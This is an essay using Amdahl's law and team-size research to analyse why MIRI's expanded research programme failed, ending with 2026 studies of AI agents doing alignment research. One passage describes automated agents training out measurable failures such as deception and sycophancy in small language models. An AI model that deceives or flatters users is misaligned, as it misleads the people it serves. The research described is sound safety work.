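Amdahl's law is a formula for how much adding people or machines can speed up a job that they can only partly share. It is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer would help less than many of his colleagues hoped.

Suppose one worker would need one unit of time for the whole job. A share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, so it takes *s* however many people there are. *N* workers can split the rest evenly, so it takes (1 − *s*)/*N*. Compared with one worker, the team is faster by a factor of

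speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

Here is what happens when a group of ten researchers doubles in size.

| | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed by 10 people | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Time needed by 20 people | 0.525 | 0.145 |
| Gain from doubling the group | About 5% | About 31% |
| Most that any number of extra people could add | 10% | 90% |

MIRI's research staff grew from about 11 to 20, which by the same formula would have made its research 4% faster in one case and 25% faster in the other. For a group that spends several million dollars a year, the expansion would be a poor use of money at 4% and a reasonable one at 25%. Nobody measured *s* at MIRI, so these figures are only an illustration.

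If *s* is large, the people who do the serial part matter far more than everyone else. With *s* = 0.5 and ten people, cutting the time for the serial work by a tenth lowers the total from 0.55 to 0.5, which is as much as MIRI could gain by hiring without limit. If the group instead doubles and looking after the newcomers makes the serial work take a tenth longer, the total rises to 0.575, so twenty people take longer than ten did.

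Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, similarly argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The people who know the project have to stop and train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. Among *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 pairs for ten people and 190 for twenty. Suppose that keeping each pair in agreement takes only 0.03% of the time one person would need for the whole job. With *s* = 0.1, ten people then take 0.2035 of that time and twenty take 0.202, so the 31% gain from doubling the team almost disappears.

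Few organisations expect every employee to keep up with all the others. Under the early secrecy rules that Jessica Taylor described, MIRI's researchers relied on an executive to connect them with colleagues who had related interests. This arrangement saves many conversations, but it also makes the executive's time part of the serial work, because two researchers who need each other have to wait for the executive to notice.

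Amdahl's formula leaves out at least two reasons to hire. It treats workers as interchangeable, but one recruit with a crucial insight could shorten the serial part when no number of ordinary recruits could. It also assumes the team knows which job to do. In conceptual research most ideas are wrong, and people can try several at once. If each idea has a 5% chance of working and the chances are independent, ten ideas give a 40% chance that at least one works, and twenty give 64%. Extra people then raise the chance of success even if no single line of work goes faster.

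The best argument for enlarging a group like MIRI is probably that more people can try more independent ideas, but MIRI did not hire with this in mind. Most of the engineers were to work on the ideas of the programme's three founders, and MIRI still wanted recruits with fairly similar research taste. If twenty ideas depend on the same mistaken assumption, they will all fail, so adding more of them does not improve the chance of success.

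### Large teams and disruptive work

Statistical evidence on team size comes mostly from published science. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans compared more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Wu's page about the data, *Small Teams Disrupt*, lists 5 million American patents and 16 million projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the rest were scientific papers.

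They scored each work by how later works cited it. When a paper opens up a new subject, later authors tend to cite it without citing the papers it drew on. When it extends an existing subject, they tend to cite it together with its predecessors. A summary on AcaWiki gives the formula:

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Here nᵢ is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, nⱼ the number that cite both, and nₖ the number that cite only the references. A score of 1 means the paper has entirely displaced its references, and −1 means every later work that cites it also cites its references. If 30 later works cite only the paper, 10 cite both and 60 cite only the references, D is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.2.

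As teams grew from one person to fifty, their papers dropped by about 70 percentiles in disruptiveness, their software by 50 and their patents by 30. Wu and colleagues found most of the effect even when they followed the same people between smaller and larger teams, so it isn't just that bolder scientists prefer small groups. John Walsh, who studies the sociology of science, pointed out in The Conversation's *Want disruptive research?* that the effect appears even between one and ten people. He thought small teams take more chances because less money and fewer careers are at stake.

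In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans said funders should behave like venture capitalists and pay for many small, "largely disconnected" efforts, most of which would fail. This is the same argument as the one about independent ideas. By that standard, the expansion money would have been better spent on several groups of three who disagreed with one another than on one group of twenty.

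Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli argued in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2025) that the measure gives papers with long reference lists lower scores for reasons unrelated to originality. Suppose the paper in the example above had a longer reference list. Ten of the 30 works that cited only the paper might also cite one of the added references, and another 50 works might cite only those references. D would then be (20 − 20)/150, or zero, although the paper's ideas are the same. Petersen and his co-authors found that the effect of team size was very small overall and turned positive for teams of eight or more.

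Missing data can instead raise the score. If a database lacks a paper's reference list, no later paper can be counted as citing those references, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1. Vincent Holst and colleagues reported in 2024 that such errors explained much of an apparent decline in disruptive science that others had found with a closely related measure.

Even if the original finding holds, it has little bearing on MIRI's growth. Wu and colleagues counted how many authors each work had, not how many staff the institution had, and an organisation of 100 people can work entirely in pairs. "Logical Induction" had five authors when MIRI's research team was barely larger than that, and MIRI's best-known public projects still had between one and five authors after the team had doubled. The study gives a reason to keep projects small, but no reason to expect an organisation to do worse by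 running more small projects.

### Other explanations for the failure

Soares gives three possible causes for the programme's failure: poor execution, a problem that was too hard, and a flawed theory. Neither the number of people nor the secrecy is among them, though another group would most want to know about those two factors before copying MIRI. There was no control group, but MIRI's other efforts differed in size and openness, so they allow a rough comparison.

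| Effort | People | Openness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Logical Induction" (2016) | Five authors | Confidential until the paper was ready, then public | A definition that an outside expert recognised as progress |
| Machine-learning agenda (2016–2017) | Five planned | Public | MIRI cut it back after about a year |
| New research directions (2017–2020) | Part of a research staff that grew from about 11 to 20 | Mostly private | "Largely failed" |
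| Infra-Bayesianism (from 2020) | Two at first | Public | A partial solution with a modest following |
| Soares's small team (2022–2023) | Three, later six | Partly private | Little output, in one member's view |

It is hard to blame the failure on MIRI having grown too large, because groups of five or six failed too. MIRI was also already reporting slower progress than it wanted at the end of 2018, when it had added only three research staff. Five more joined in 2019, and progress was still disappointing. One would expect this if most of the work had to be done in sequence, but equally if the theory was wrong, since adding people can't make a wrong theory work.

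Secrecy is a slightly better explanation, but only a partial one, since the machine-learning agenda was public and still stalled. Isolation does make mistakes last longer. Thomas Kwa, a member of the small team, said he would have left earlier if he had heard Buck Shlegeris's objections sooner, and the engineers on the new directions had even fewer people to hear objections from. On this view, secrecy may have delayed MIRI's recognition of the programme's difficulties by months or years, though it did not cause them.

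The choice of problem is the explanation that best fits the table. Both of the relative successes started from a question that mathematicians could already nearly state: how to assign probabilities to unproved statements, and how to learn when the truth is not among one's hypotheses. The new directions aimed at a replacement for gradient descent that would be "transparent" and easy to align, but nobody had defined either property. The table is a biased sample, though, because it includes MIRI's best-known successes and omits small projects that quietly failed.

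The shortage of managers that Shlegeris described is closely connected with how much of the work had to be done serially. More managers would have helped if the founders had known what to build and lacked the time to explain it, but managers would have had little to pass on if the founders were still working that out. Soares's account of 2019 suggests that he was still working it out for at least part of the programme.

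MIRI may also have stopped too early. Augustin-Louis Cauchy described gradient descent in 1847, but it only became a popular way to train networks with several layers in 1986, and such networks did not clearly beat other methods at recognising images until 2012. MIRI gave its alternative less than four years, so three years without a result is weak evidence against the idea. The people who understood the work best lost most of their hope in it, and those who stayed to rescue it had reported nothing by 2024, which is stronger evidence.

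The most likely account combines several of these explanations. MIRI chose a problem that was too vague to divide among engineers and didn't allow enough time for the concepts to mature. Its isolation and lack of managers probably added to the difficulty. The size of the team seems to have mattered least. If so, the programme would still have failed with fewer people, though it would have cost less.

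### Kosoy's criticism

Vanessa Kosoy, who worked on infra-Bayesianism with MIRI's support, accused MIRI of a "not invented here" attitude. She credits it with solid contributions and important progress in agent foundations. But she thinks it missed an opportunity to do much more because it was something of an echo chamber, relied too heavily on its founders' ideas, was poorly organised, and out of hubris paid too little attention to earlier research. She also thinks it should have looked for tools instead of problems. Her explanation applies to all of MIRI's projects, so comparing them with each other cannot test it.

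Kosoy noted that outside academics had made the same complaint in the reviews Open Philanthropy collected in 2016. But she thought the attitude was self-reinforcing, so there was little anyone could do about it. She had mostly kept quiet while MIRI was paying her, although MIRI never pressured her to.

Kosoy was an associate who worked on different problems, and her criticism was of MIRI's general habits. It is plausible for the new directions because optimisation has a large literature. A group that wants to replace gradient descent could easily spend a year rediscovering why somebody abandoned a method in the 1990s. The code is private, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

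She also disagrees with MIRI about how many people this kind of research can use. She says her own programme has significant room for strong mathematicians who are good at "approximately-concrete problems", even if they contribute little to the philosophy. She expects most contributors to need the skills and knowledge of someone with a PhD. Before 2017, MIRI thought it could use only people able to turn a philosophical puzzle into mathematics by themselves.

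Both could be right about their own work, because *s* changes as a subject matures. At the start there may be only one confused question, and a second person can do little except discuss it with the first. Once somebody has written down a good definition, it raises dozens of separate questions that different mathematicians can work on at the same time, such as what an agent that fits the definition can learn, how quickly it can learn, and whether a simpler version does as well. Soares described the same change in the history of physics. In his view, fields began to build "properly and quickly" once someone had made the early intuitions precise enough to pass accurately between many researchers.

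The two accounts therefore agree that definitions come before large teams. In 2018 MIRI thought its new directions were far enough along to hire for, because one result seemed to lead to the next question. This seems to have been premature, or at least MIRI has not made public any progress that came from those questions. Kosoy has better evidence that her programme has reached that stage, since its definitions are public and others have published results that use them. But only a few people have done so in six years, and she has an interest in attracting more. The idea that ten more mathematicians would make it progress much faster is still a forecast, as it was for MIRI's engineers.

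### What AI researchers can and cannot speed up

A group starting MIRI's programme today could give much of the programming to AI agents instead of flying engineers to Bodega Bay to recruit them. Agents are cheap and plentiful, so hiring would no longer be a problem. Experiments published in 2026 give some idea of how much else agents would change.

The most encouraging results come from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which studied ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers can already measure, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistakes. For each one, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small language model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents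 reduced all ten failures, and their best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents, because the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the researchers could not. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy results, so it is partly due to luck.

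Some of their other findings bear on MIRI's choices. The agents normally posted their results to a shared forum. In one test, agents without the forum achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement instead of 23.3%. Agents that skipped the review of earlier research achieved 20.7% instead of 29.4%. These results fit the objections to secrecy between colleagues and Kosoy's complaint about neglected literature. But Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once, and sharing results may help an agent raise its score for different reasons than it helps a mathematician.

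The agents' work also showed why adding more workers may not bring more variety. When they studied the tendency to agree with users, 98% of their methods belonged to one family, which the published literature already favoured. When a judge rejected proposals that weren't novel enough, the agents came up with more unusual methods, and some of these worked better. A funder who wants many independent attempts therefore can't get them just by running more copies of one model.

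In another experiment, 30 runs started from a human researcher's idea and 30 from the agents' own, and both groups did about equally well. The research still needed human direction, since people had already chosen the failures and the tests. The agents also received a score every half hour, so they could see whether they were getting closer. MIRI's engineers had no such test for whether they had the right definition of transparency.

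In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) provide evidence that AI can also shorten the serial part of some research. They gave models and human experts a fixed machine learning problem and let them decide which experiments to run. A separate AI system wrote all the code, so the results depended on judgement rather than programming. Each participant had one chip, ran one experiment at a time and could use at most 40 hours of computing. The best human attempts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

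Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while more chips only allow more experiments in each round. A researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer rounds. Under Amdahl's law, reducing the share of work that must be done in sequence raises the limit on how much the work can be sped up, which adding workers cannot do. However, Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and results that are easy to check, and the model did not have to decide which problem was worth solving.

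The evidence is less favourable for that kind of judgement. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced safety researchers to rate research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 and to discuss their disagreements in pairs. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one had scored clearly higher and the researchers were confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so 77% of the time. Almost all the models scored close to chance.

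This is much weaker evidence than the agents' success at measurable tasks. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5's result is hard to distinguish from chance. It did better, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different questions. The researchers could discuss and revise their opinions, while the models could not, and a LessWrong reader of *TASTE* doubted that either group had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark also measures agreement with people, not whether a proposal would work. MIRI's history shows how much these can differ, since its senior researchers were confident about the new directions in 2018.

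*IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by comparing AI proposals with the papers scientists went on to publish in 2026. Six models read the literature in four fields up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. These covered much the same tasks and methods as the scientists' papers, but rarely took the same concrete approach. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest behind the human ones on expected chance of success. AI proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so they were probably poor ideas rather than good ones that scientists had missed.

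None of these tests covers the work of finding a definition. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, with three benchmarks for arguments in philosophy and similar subjects where no experiment can settle the matter. They argue that AI systems will need this ability if they are to help people understand and plan for the risks of AI. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) expects that in the meantime AI systems will take over tasks that have a numerical score to improve, giving people more time to decide which scores matter.

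Amdahl's law shows how much that division could achieve. Suppose half of a ten-person group's work is serial, and AI agents instantly do the other half, which the ten people had been sharing equally. The group then works 10% faster. If only a tenth of the work is serial, it works 90% faster. Until AI systems can also do the conceptual part, they will most help research that already has precise definitions. Kosoy's programme is in a better position than MIRI's was, because an AI system that proves theorems can start on any question she has stated. Before such a system could have helped MIRI find a replacement for gradient descent, somebody would have had to specify what would count as one.
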